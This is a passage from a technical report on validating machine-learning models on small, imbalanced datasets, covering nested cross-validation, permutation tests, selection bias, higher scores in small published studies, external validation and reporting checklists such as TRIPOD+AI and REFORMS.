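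Bertran and colleagues also derive a guarantee for agents that learn only whether each new model beats the previous best. With 5,000 validation cases, up to 50 models and up to seven improvements, each model that becomes the best has a measured accuracy within 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence that this holds for all such models at once. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of validation cases, so with 100 cases it would be 17 to 33 points.

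## Does nested cross-validation remove the inflation?

Nested cross-validation removes most of the selection bias from tuning and comparing models, provided the analyst repeats every choice inside the outer training folds. But with ten positive cases, the score is still very noisy, and the inner folds are so small that the search often picks a mediocre model.

### One cross-validation inside another

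The method treats the search for the best model as part of the learning procedure. Call each combination of preprocessing, classifier and settings a configuration. The steps are:

1. Divide the dataset into stratified outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining cases into stratified inner folds.
3. Cross-validate every configuration on the inner folds and pick the one with the best score.
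4. Train that configuration on all the cases outside the outer test fold.
5. Score the resulting model on the outer fold set aside.
6. Do the same for every other outer fold and combine the results.

In the running example, five outer folds leave 80 patients for training, 8 of them positive. Four inner folds then put 20 patients in each inner test set, 2 of them positive, and leave 6 positives for inner training. With 20 configurations, each outer fold needs 4 × 20 fits for the search and one more for the winner, so the score takes

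5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 fits

The idea of nested cross-validation predates the name. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, trace it to Stone's 1974 paper. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, use the name for a different method, which Bates and colleagues developed to measure uncertainty. For some penalised regressions, they compute that method's interval from a single model fit.

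### Which model does the score describe?

The combined score from the five outer folds estimates how well the whole procedure, including the search, performs when it has 80 patients to learn from. It does not describe any one configuration, because the search may select a different one in each fold.

To get a model for use, the analyst runs the search once more on all 100 patients, then trains a model with the best settings on all of them. With five folds, this takes another 5 × 20 + 1 = 101 fits, bringing the total to 506. Ordinary cross-validation with tuning would have produced the same model, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, so nesting changes only the reported score.

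Krstajic and colleagues stress that a nested cross-validation score evaluates a model together with the protocol used to search for it. If one analyst tries three settings and another tries seventeen, their nested scores will generally differ even if both end up with the same final model, because the outer folds tested two different searches.

Some analysts skip the last search and average the predictions of the models they already have. In the running example, these could be the five outer models or all 20 inner models of the winning configurations. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, compared such options on 32 datasets and found that nested cross-validation was unbiased only when the final model came from a new search followed by refitting. The R package *nestedcv* selects features inside the outer folds and fits its final model on the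 whole dataset.

### Five designs tested on noise

Varma and Simon showed that nesting removes the optimism on datasets of 40 cases. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) varied the dataset size from 20 to 1,000 cases. Each dataset had two equal classes and 50 features of pure noise, so an unbiased accuracy estimate would average 50%. They ran each validation design 50 times at each size, with two learning procedures. One combined a support vector machine with a feature selector that repeatedly drops the least useful feature. The other was a logistic regression on the ten features that differed most between the classes.

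| Design | Features selected on | Settings tuned on | Accuracy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out split | training part | training part | about 50% |
| Nested, ten folds | training folds | training folds | about 50% |
| Only feature selection nested | training folds | all cases | above 50% at 56% of sizes (support vector machine) or 2% (logistic regression) |
| Only tuning nested | all cases | training folds | above 50% at every size |
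| "K-fold" | all cases | all cases | well above 50%, and still above it with 1,000 cases |

"Above" here means a statistically significant difference. For the first two designs, 96.5% of the tests found no significant difference from 50%.

Selecting features on all the cases caused much more bias than tuning on them. This was partly because both procedures relied heavily on feature selection and tuned only two settings each. Vabalas and colleagues note that tuning could matter more in procedures that select no features. With 100 cases, a larger grid of settings increased the bias of the support vector machine but not of the logistic regression. More features increased the bias of both, and the ratio of features to cases predicted the size of the bias well.

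Their conclusion that k-fold cross-validation is biased applies to the design they call "K-fold", in which they select features and settings before making the folds. That order causes the bias, and ordinary k-fold cross-validation of a complete, fixed procedure does not have it, however small the dataset.

When Vabalas and colleagues made ten of the features informative, the nested and hold-out accuracies rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from around 700 cases. The "K-fold" design often gave 100% accuracy with fewer than 60 cases. It exceeded nested cross-validation by less than it had on noise, so the error matters most when the features carry little signal.

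The simulations also show that the inflation does not arise because small samples approximate randomness badly. Combrisson and Jerbi had suggested this explanation after finding accuracies above chance on small random datasets, but it would have made the nested and hold-out scores too high as well.

### Noisy scores and unstable choices

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off on a single dataset. Krstajic and colleagues repeated nested cross-validation 50 times on 79 chemical compounds, predicting which ones cross from the blood into the brain. The error rate ranged from about 13% to 23%, depending only on how they divided the compounds. They recommend reporting the average, lowest and highest values from many repeats.

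They also read this range as the model's possible error on new compounds, but the variation between repeats doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 79 compounds. For 14 errors in 79 compounds, an error rate near the middle of the range, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 28%.

Splitting the data differently also changed which model was selected. In 50 cross-validations of the same compounds, the best penalty for a logistic regression ranged from at most 0.09 to at least 0.28. Krstajic and colleagues therefore repeat the inner search as well. Repeating both loops 50 times would take about a million model fits in the running example.

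The inner search is even less reliable when positives are rare. In the running example, the inner score of a configuration with a true AUC of 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.105, by the AUC variance formula given earlier. Suppose a second configuration is truly better by 0.03, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The better configuration then scores higher only about two times in three. Nested cross-validation correctly reflects these mistakes in its performance estimate, but it does not prevent them.

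Krstajic and colleagues do not stratify the folds in the inner search, arguing that many repeats make stratification redundant. This is poor advice for a rare class, because some inner folds could have no positives.

With even fewer positives, tuning becomes impossible. Steinert and colleagues tried to recognise the digit 1 in a sample of 25 images, two of which showed it. When one of these is in the outer test fold, only the other is left for the inner folds, so no inner split can have a positive in both its training and test data. With feature selection, the Matthews correlation fell to zero.

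In the simulations in *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, the variance of nested cross-validation depended on how the model penalised its coefficients, and a single split was the least stable method. These results do not fully support Baygin and colleagues, who list higher variance as a general drawback of nesting.

### Could chance explain the score?

A permutation test checks whether a procedure could have got its score if the features had nothing to do with the labels:

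1. Calculate the score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases, leaving the features as they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again, including the search, and record the score.
4. Repeat the shuffling B times and count how many shuffled scores, m, are at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is

p = (m + 1) / (B + 1)

The permutation test's p-value is the probability of scoring at least as high as the observed score if the features were unrelated to the labels. With 999 shuffles, the nested procedure in the running example would need 405,000 model fits.

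In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) study this test and a second one that shuffles each feature's values among cases of the same class. The second test preserves each feature's link to the label but breaks the links between features, so it shows whether the classifier uses those links.

Steinert and colleagues combined the first test with five repeats of nested cross-validation. They used students' other answers to predict whether each student would answer a physics question correctly, both in the full set of 515 students and in two smaller samples.

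| Students | Average Matthews correlation | Lowest and highest of five runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 0.15 |

One run on 25 students could have suggested that the model works as well as it does with 515. The average and the p-value both support a more cautious conclusion. The lowest possible p-value with the 50 shuffles used here is 0.02, and Steinert and colleagues recommend at least 999 shuffles. Repeats also make the test more sensitive. For the 25 students, the p-values from single runs averaged 0.35.

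Steinert and colleagues make the common mistake of describing the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It is the probability of getting a score at least as good as the observed one if the features were uninformative. A high p-value also does not show that the features are uninformative. In their synthetic data, every feature was slightly informative, but the average p-value was about 0.3 with 50 cases and fell below 0.05 only at around 230 cases.

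An analyst has to shuffle the labels before any step that uses them. If the analyst oversamples the whole dataset and then shuffles, copies of the same patient get different labels. The model gains nothing from recognising the copies, so the scores on shuffled labels stay near chance, and the real score, inflated by leakage, looks highly significant. If the analyst shuffles first and then repeats the same flawed steps, the scores on shuffled labels are inflated too.

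A permutation test can account for selection without nesting. The analyst records the best of the 20 ordinary cross-validated scores, repeats the search on each shuffled dataset, and compares the original best score with the best scores from the shuffled datasets. This gives a valid test of whether there is any signal, but the winning score is still too high.

### Choices outside the loops

Nesting corrects only for the choices that the inner search repeats. If the analyst sees a disappointing outer score, adds another classifier and tries again, they are using the outer folds to select a model. Moving the new classifier into the inner loop does not fully undo this, because the decision to add it came from the outer results. A third loop would not help, because the computer can't repeat the analyst's judgement on each training set.

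Even rerunning an unchanged procedure allows selection if only the best run is reported. In the sample of 50 students, choosing the best of the five runs would raise the reported Matthews correlation from 0.40 to 0.52. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and reporting their average.

### Is nesting needed to choose a classifier?

Wainer and Cawley argue that nested cross-validation is usually unnecessary for choosing between classifiers, because a bias shared equally by all of them leaves their ranking unchanged. They compared it with "flat" cross-validation, which tunes and compares the classifiers on the same folds, using 12 types of classifier on 115 two-class datasets. They used each method to choose a classifier on half of a dataset and measured that classifier's accuracy on the other half, six times per dataset.

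Both methods chose the same classifier in 62% of cases, and in 71% when the only options were random forests, support vector machines and gradient boosting (which adds many small decision trees one after another). Where the choices differed, the accuracies were usually close. Wainer and Cawley used the size of the error in the nested estimate as the threshold for "close", and the average difference in accuracy was 0.4 percentage points below it.

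That threshold is lenient for small datasets, where the estimate can be far off, and a difference smaller than the noise may still be worth having. But the practical argument is convincing for someone who only wants a good classifier, and Krstajic and colleagues agree that they can skip nesting.

The argument does not apply to the reported score, which is still biased, or to research comparing classifiers. On average, gradient boosting ranked first under flat cross-validation and third under nested cross-validation, while random forests moved from third to first. Gradient boosting had the most settings to tune, so its flat score probably gained the most from luck. All 12 classifiers had at most three settings to tune, and Wainer and Cawley are less confident about methods with many more.

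Demircioğlu objects that Wainer and Cawley's datasets had more cases than features. In the 32 radiomics datasets, which usually had many more features than cases, simple k-fold cross-validation gave clearly biased estimates. Neither study focuses on very rare classes, and Wainer and Cawley measured only accuracy, so the 62% agreement may not hold for a dataset like the clinic's.

### Correcting the winner's score without new models

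Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a cheaper way to remove selection bias. It extends their bootstrap of the test-fold predictions, described earlier, to all the configurations at once:

1. Draw as many cases as the dataset has, with replacement.
2. Find the configuration with the best score on the cases drawn.
3. Score that configuration on the cases not drawn.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 3.

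Each draw simulates the search, then tests the selected configuration on cases not used to select it. The running example needs 101 fits, including the final model, instead of 506. With a single configuration, there is no selection to correct for, so the result approaches the ordinary cross-validated score.

In simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the uncorrected accuracy of the selected configuration was too high by up to 17 percentage points. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was slightly more pessimistic, by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 at worst, with 20 cases. This is probably because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, leaving less data for selecting a configuration.

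Tsamardinos and colleagues also tried 610 configurations on samples from nine real datasets. Both methods had low bias, although nested cross-validation overestimated the AUC by about 0.03 on two of the datasets with 40 cases. Avoiding nesting frees computation for repeating the search. Ten repeats took about as many fits as nesting and, with 40 or more cases, gave better final models on most of the datasets. This result is a good argument against nesting when computation is limited.

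However, all nine datasets had classes of equal size. In the running example, each draw leaves out only three or four of the ten positives on average, and about 1% of draws leave out none. Drawing the positives and negatives separately makes it far rarer for a draw to leave out no positives. The correction also pools predictions from different folds, which has the drawbacks for the AUC described earlier.

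An earlier shortcut, by Robert and Ryan Tibshirani, takes the selected configuration's error in each fold and subtracts the lowest error any configuration achieved in that fold. It then adds the average difference to the selected configuration's overall error. This method overcorrects when folds are small. With one case per fold, at least one configuration will probably get each case right, so the lowest error in every fold is zero and the correction doubles the selected configuration's error. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that it could turn an error rate of 70% into 140%.

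### Fixing a simple model in advance

An analyst who chooses one configuration before seeing the data has no selection bias to remove. Five-fold cross-validation then takes six fits, five for the folds and one for the final model, and the computation saved by not nesting can go into repeating the cross-validation. Baygin and colleagues similarly argue that nesting may add little when a fully prespecified model is tested once on a large untouched set.

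The fixed model may be worse than one the search would have found. How much worse depends on how much the configurations differ in true performance. Suppose the inner scores of the clinic's 20 configurations have the noise and correlation assumed above. If the configurations' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, the formula from the previous section implies that the one with the best inner score is better than a typical configuration by about 0.03. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the gain is only 0.004. A sensible default should also be better than a typical configuration, so the search would gain less over it.

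Experiments have given mixed results. When Steinert and colleagues removed tuning and feature selection from their procedure, the Matthews correlation hardly changed with 515 students (from 0.36 to 0.37), but fell from 0.40 to 0.18 with 50. Wainer and Cawley tested always using a random forest, the best classifier on average in their study. The loss of accuracy compared with choosing a classifier by nested cross-validation exceeded their threshold by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

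*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models internally represent whether a statement is correct, compared using a fixed setting with tuning it by nested cross-validation. The fixed setting gave an AUC 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another, both well within the spread between folds. The paper concludes that tuning does not inflate its scores. But the fixed setting was not selected in this comparison, so the result shows only that nested tuning made little difference.

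A setting counts as fixed only if it comes from earlier studies, other data or knowledge of the problem. If the analyst kept a "default" because it did well on these patients, it was chosen by an unrecorded search. For the clinic, a penalised logistic regression with a few features chosen on medical grounds is a reasonable starting point. A search is worth adding if there is good reason to expect large differences between configurations, and it should be small enough to repeat inside every outer fold.

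## Do published results from small datasets run high?

In several fields, especially psychiatric brain imaging, studies with fewer participants tend to report higher accuracy, although models usually improve with more data. The best-supported explanation is that small studies often produce scores far above or below the true accuracy, and researchers mostly publish the high ones. Leakage adds to the gap, and part of the gap may be real, because small studies can recruit more uniform patients.

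### Smaller studies, higher scores

Vabalas and colleagues searched for studies, up to April 2019, that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. They found 55 that predicted two classes and reported accuracy, and the median study had 80 participants. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounts statistically for about half of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 among nine studies using other data, such as gene activity or eye movements.

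Reviews of other conditions show weaker negative correlations between sample size and accuracy. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found correlations of −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* gives −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for first episodes of psychosis, after excluding one outlier. Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging studies and also found that accuracy generally fell as samples grew. These reviews probably share many studies, so they don't confirm the pattern independently.

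*Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* found no clear sign that small studies reported better results, although it included too few studies to rule out such a difference.

### How many papers have leakage?

The best-known count of papers with leakage is in Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They collected 22 papers that documented errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The list includes the 21 preterm-birth studies that Vandewiele and colleagues criticised.

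This total cannot show what share of the literature has leakage, because the 648 studies don't come from a defined sample. A study enters the list only if someone has reviewed its field and found errors. About half of the 41 entries don't include the number of studies reviewed. Among the rest, the affected share ranges from 15% of 122 neuroimaging studies to all 17 studies in a review of satellite imaging. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648.

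Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They also define leakage more broadly than this report does, including having no test set, using features that would not be available in practice, and testing on an unrepresentative sample. Their count is not limited to small studies.

Their own reanalysis of civil-war prediction covered a defined set of 12 papers with complete code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. Correcting the leakage removed the advantage in three of them and reduced the difference in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth. This suggests that errors may be more common among striking results than ordinary ones.

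A score can be very uncertain even without leakage. In one of the other eight papers, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and was not significantly better than the baselines.

### Why would small studies report higher scores?

The correlation with sample size has four main explanations. For each one, the table shows what should happen to the gap between small and large studies if it alone were true.

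| Explanation | Exclude studies with leakage or selection | Publish every result | Compare only similar tasks | Retest on similar new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage and selection within studies | gap disappears | gap remains | gap remains | small studies' scores fall |
| Chance and selective publication | gap remains | gap disappears | gap remains | small studies' scores fall |
| More uniform patients in small studies | gap remains | gap remains | gap remains | scores hold up |
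| Harder tasks in large studies | gap remains | gap remains | gap disappears | scores hold up |

Pulini, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *Classification Accuracy of Neuroimaging Biomarkers in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, tested whether small studies still report higher accuracy when leaky studies are excluded. Of 69 ADHD studies, 11 had used test cases to select features, nine had no separate test data and eight did not describe their methods clearly enough to judge. Among the remaining 41, accuracy still fell as sample size rose, averaging 84.5% in the quarter of studies with the smallest samples and 68.1% in the quarter with the largest. The studies that had used test cases to select features averaged 83.6%.

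Leakage in feature selection therefore cannot explain the whole gap. But Pulini and colleagues took the best model from each study, so selection bias could still have raised the scores. Of the 41 studies, 25 came from one contest, ADHD-200, which pooled data from several sites, so comparing small studies with large ones may partly mean comparing other datasets with this unusually varied one.

**Chance and selective publication.** Flint and colleagues show how much chance alone can change a score. A standard classifier had an accuracy of 61% on their brain scans from 934 people with depression and 934 without. They drew 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people and ran leave-one-out cross-validation on every sample. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% in samples of 20 people, and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100.

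The errors went in both directions, so small studies would not look better on average if researchers published them all. But if journals accepted only results significantly better than guessing, published accuracies would fall as sample size grew, even if every study had the same true accuracy. By a simple binomial test with two equal classes and a one-sided 5% threshold, the minimum significant accuracy is 75% for a study of 20 people, 59% for 100 and 53% for 1,000.

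Publishing only results that reach a fixed accuracy has a similar effect. In Flint and colleagues' experiment, 13% of the samples of 20 reached 70% accuracy, compared with 2% of the samples of 100. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would imply averages of about 53% and 58%. Publishing only accuracies of 70% or more would raise the averages to about 78% and 72%, making the smaller studies look better.

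Prediction contests avoid much of this selection because the organisers hold back the test labels and score every entry. In a 2018 contest to detect depression from the scans of 2,240 people, 49 teams achieved accuracies of 60% to 65%, whereas many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. In the ADHD-200 contest, the average accuracy was 56% and the best imaging algorithm reached 61.5%, according to *Resting-State Functional Connectivity Predicts Attention Problems in Children*. A team that used only demographic information did better still.

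Some reviews check for selective publication with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. If small studies with poor results went unpublished, the plot is lopsided. The psychosis review and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based prediction of tuberculosis treatment failure* both found lopsided plots. But any of the four explanations could produce a lopsided plot, so it is weak evidence for selective publication in particular.

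Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, argue that the high scores in small studies may be partly real because the patients are more alike. Small schizophrenia studies reached accuracies of 90% or more, but none with over 150 people per group reached 70%. Researchers can recruit similar patients from one area for a small study, but for a large one they usually have to accept a wider range of ages, symptoms and stages of illness.

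They model this with an effect size d, the distance between the average model outputs for patients and healthy people, divided by the spread within each group. If the outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, the accuracy is

Φ(d / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two types of patient share a fraction f of the brain differences that a model can use. Training on both types multiplies d by √[(1 + f)/2], and training on one type and testing on the other multiplies it by f.

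An accuracy of 90% within one type corresponds to d = 2.56. If the two types share half of their differences, a model trained on both is 87% accurate, and a model transferred from one to the other is 74% accurate. Even if they share nothing, the combined model is 82% accurate. A fall from 90% to below 70% would therefore require more than two types of patient, or another cause as well.

Flint and colleagues' experiment cannot rule out this explanation, because a random sample from a varied dataset is less uniform than a deliberately narrow one. The best test would be to apply a small study's model to new patients recruited by the same clinic under the same criteria. There is some evidence against the explanation in a study by Abraham and colleagues, cited by Varoquaux. Pooling data from several sites improved predictions of autism, although it also gave the models more training data.

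**Harder tasks.** If the correlation arose only because large studies took on harder disorders, it should vanish within each disorder. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* partly supports this explanation, with a rank correlation of −0.32 across all its studies but 0.02 for schizophrenia. For autism, however, it was −0.42, and most of the correlations given earlier also come from single disorders, so a mixture of disorders is unlikely to be the main cause. Tasks can still differ within a disorder, since distinguishing people with ADHD from healthy people may be easier than distinguishing them from people with another psychiatric condition.

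### What happens with new patients?

External validation tests a finished model on data collected separately from the development data, for example at another hospital or in a later year. Scores are usually lower than in internal tests. In the meta-analysis *Magnetic resonance imaging–based machine learning classification of schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, average sensitivity was 79.9% in internal tests and 69.2% in external ones. The gap was smaller in *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Lymphovascular Space Invasion in Cervical Cancer*, where the pooled AUC was 0.88 internally and 0.84 externally.

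A fall in the score does not prove that the internal estimate was inflated. Apart from chance error in the external test, the difference has two parts:

internal score − external score = (internal score − true performance in the original population) + (true performance in the original population − true performance in the new one)

Only the part in the first brackets is an error in the internal estimate. The rest is a real change in performance, which can occur because the new patients are older, the hospital uses different equipment, or doctors have changed how they diagnose the disease. The two parts can offset each other, so an inflated internal score may appear to hold up if the new patients are easier to classify.

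*Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a diabetes model's AUC fell from 0.794 internally to 0.717 in a large US health survey. The paper concludes that internal validation heavily overestimates real-world performance, but the population and the definition of diabetes both changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects inflated internal results. The development data used laboratory tests to identify diabetes, while the survey asked people whether they had it. People with undiagnosed diabetes would count as healthy in the survey, so correctly identifying them would lower the model's score.

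The model's precision also fell, from 43.8% to 22.3%, partly because prevalence was 18.5% in the development data and 13.3% in the survey. With the internal sensitivity of 76.2% and specificity of 69.5%, the precision formula gives 36% at the higher prevalence and 28% at the lower. Prevalence alone would therefore reduce precision by about a quarter, with no error in the internal estimate. (The published 43.8% is higher than the other published figures imply.)

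Models trained on large datasets show even bigger drops. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes models trained on four public collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 100,000 images. The best model had an AUC between 0.848 and 0.944 on images from its own collection, but the AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 in the worst cases on images from other collections. Differences in patients, equipment and labelling can explain drops of this size, but small samples cannot.

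Researchers can also disagree about why accuracy drops. Roth cites a study by Recht and colleagues in which image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on a new test set built to match the old one. Roth treats this as evidence that years of reusing the old test set had inflated scores on it. Recht and colleagues attributed the loss to slightly harder images in the new set, because the models that did best on the old set also tended to do best on the new one.

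*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes separating the causes by scoring external patients who resemble the development cohort separately from those who do not. If a model does well on similar patients and badly on the rest, the internal estimate was probably sound and the population changed. If it also does badly on similar patients, inflation is more likely. But two datasets can define the outcome differently even when their patients have similar features, as in the diabetes example, and the comparison works only if the definitions match.

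### A near-perfect score without much leakage

A score can be almost free of inflation and still be weak evidence of clinical usefulness, as in the chronic kidney disease dataset that Yang and Zhao reanalysed. Of the 400 records, 250 came from people with the disease. An earlier study had reported accuracies of 98% to 99%. Yang and Zhao repeated the analysis with all preprocessing inside the folds, and one of the best models had a cross-validated accuracy of 98.7%. It also classified 118 of 120 held-out records correctly. When they deliberately preprocessed all the data first, the average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

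The high scores seem to come mainly from the features. Many are laboratory results that doctors use to diagnose kidney disease or that change once the disease is established. Without the kidney, urine and blood measurements, accuracy fell to 89%. The records have no dates, so nobody can check whether the measurements came before the diagnosis. The results therefore show that a model can separate these two groups of records, but not that it could detect the disease early.

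Missing values also reveal the diagnosis. Records from people with the disease lacked 3.6 measurements on average, compared with 0.7 for the others. Yang and Zhao trained models only on which values were missing and got AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88. Cross-validation can't distinguish this from real predictive ability because the same pattern occurs in every fold. The pattern could disappear at another hospital where doctors order tests differently.

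Deleting incomplete records does not solve the problem, because it removes 83% of the people with the disease but only 23% of the others, leaving 158 records. Several models had perfect cross-validated scores on these records, but this smaller set of patients appears easier to classify. Baygin and colleagues warn that no internal validation method can correct for an unrepresentative cohort or a poorly chosen outcome. For this dataset, the next useful test would be on patients from another hospital, using only measurements taken before their diagnosis.

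## What should a report state, and how can a reader check it?

A report should state how many independent cases and positives the score depends on, which cases the researchers used to fit each step, and how many other versions of the analysis they tried. With the class counts and a few scores, a reader can often work out whether the results are arithmetically possible. To find leakage, the reader usually also needs the code or the individual predictions.

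### What the standards cover

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that any paper on a medical prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions for judging the quality of such a study, 18 of them about how the researchers evaluated the model. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for any field that uses a model's performance as scientific evidence. *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) is a similar list for biology.

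The table shows what each one covers, with item numbers in brackets. DOME doesn't number its items. For PROBAST+AI, the numbers refer to the questions on model evaluation.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | REFORMS | DOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class counts | participants and outcome events in each analysis (21) | reasonable sample size (4.2) | cases per class, and people as well as rows (3e) | positives and negatives |
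| Resampling | use of the data (12a), method of internal validation (12c) | every development step repeated in the resampling (4.6) | details of splits or folds, with class counts (5c) | size and independence of the splits |
| Imbalance | methods used, reasons and recalibration (13) | evaluation on data without correction for imbalance (4.4) | all changes to the data (4c) | listed as a concern, with no question of its own |
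| Leakage | no separate item | evidence that the researchers avoided it (4.5) | preprocessing, duplicates and illegitimate features (6a–6c) | statement that test data played no part in feature selection, preprocessing or tuning |
| Uncertainty | confidence intervals (23a) | no separate question | estimates and their method (7b) | confidence intervals and tests |
| Baseline | no separate item | no separate question | appropriate baselines (5f) | simple baselines |
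| Release | data and code (18e, 18f) | no separate question | data, code and a script (2a–2e) | data with the exact splits; code recommended |

TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper could satisfy it by openly describing a flawed analysis. PROBAST+AI is the better tool for judging whether the score is biased. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested in 2023 that leakage was common partly because reporting checklists did not address it. REFORMS and PROBAST+AI now address it explicitly.

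None of the four checklists has an item on whether the folds were stratified, how many times cross-validation was repeated, or how the fold scores were combined. None requires the number of configurations and seeds tried, although REFORMS requires a description of every model trained. REFORMS is the most useful on folds because item 5c includes the number of cases of each class in each split. An author could satisfy item 21 of TRIPOD+AI by reporting ten positives in total, without revealing that some folds had none.

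The guidance on oversampling can also be misread. Kapoor and colleagues write that researchers must oversample "separately on each fold". Someone who took this literally might oversample the test fold too, which would raise precision and F1 even without leakage. A reader could catch this error with question 4.4 of PROBAST+AI, which requires test data with the original class balance.

### Do researchers follow the standards?

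Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 22 machine-learning studies against TRIPOD+AI and found that they met 28% of the applicable items on average. Nine studies fully reported the number of participants and events in each analysis, one fully described how it used the data, and none met the item on performance estimates with confidence intervals.

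These studies all appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so they cannot show whether the guideline works. The scoring was strict, since a study failed an item if it left out any part. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies, reports average adherence of 60%, though only seven met the item on class imbalance. The two reviews may differ as much in how they scored papers as in the papers they scored. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a standard scoring system intended to make such comparisons easier.

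Incomplete reporting makes leakage hard to judge. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* found that 25 of 40 studies selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data, which is evidence of an error. Of the 32 studies that rescaled their features, 25 did not say whether they had used only the training data, so a reader can't tell whether they made an error at that step. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older version of PROBAST because its reviewers expected the new one to measure mostly missing information.

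Statistical comparisons are no better in prestigious journals. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, found 1,875 studies in high-impact journals that used cross-validation to compare models. Of these, 54% did not make clear whether they had used any statistical test or confidence interval. Among 210 studies that clearly tested differences using results from the folds, 204 wrongly treated those results as independent.

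Zeng and colleagues found no sign that stricter journal policies or shared code reduced this error. But only six of the 210 studies avoided it, so the comparison had little chance of detecting a benefit.

Checklists may do more to increase the sharing of code and data than to prevent statistical errors, because an editor can check for a missing file much more easily than for an invalid interval. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018. The share rose above 75% the next year, when the conference introduced a checklist, though other causes may have contributed. Promises to share data later are often broken. In another survey, researchers did not provide the data for 93% of the 1,792 papers that offered it on request.

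### A minimum report

The failures described in earlier sections suggest eight things that every report should include:

1. The number of independent units and positives, in total and in each fold, and the number of rows if it is different.
2. How the researchers made the folds, including any stratification and grouping, the number of repeats and the random seeds.
3. Which cases each learned step used. This covers missing values, scaling, feature selection, oversampling, tuning and the threshold.
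4. Every configuration, seed and alternative analysis tried, including abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing what to report.
5. How the researchers combined the fold scores, and what they did with undefined ones.
6. An interval, the method behind it, and the number of independent cases it assumes.
7. The score of a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the common class.
8. The code, the fold assignments and the prediction for each case when it was in the test fold.

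The fourth item is the hardest to enforce, because a reader cannot see an analysis that nobody recorded. Researchers can make the record more credible by registering their plan before looking at the outcomes and having their software log every run.

For the last item, a small file with one row per patient per repeat is enough. Each row needs a patient code, the fold, the true label and the predicted risk. Anyone could then recompute the metrics and intervals without seeing the patients' medical measurements. Listing the folds is more reliable than giving only a seed, since the same seed may produce different folds in another version of the software. If even this file might identify someone, the researchers could release synthetic data, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. Readers could use synthetic data to check that the code runs, but not to confirm the reported score.

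Suppose the clinic in the running example writes this:

> We used stratified 10-fold cross-validation and obtained an accuracy of 87%.

Baygin and colleagues call this kind of statement insufficient. It would be equally true of a sound analysis and of one that selected features on all 100 patients first. A useful version takes a paragraph:

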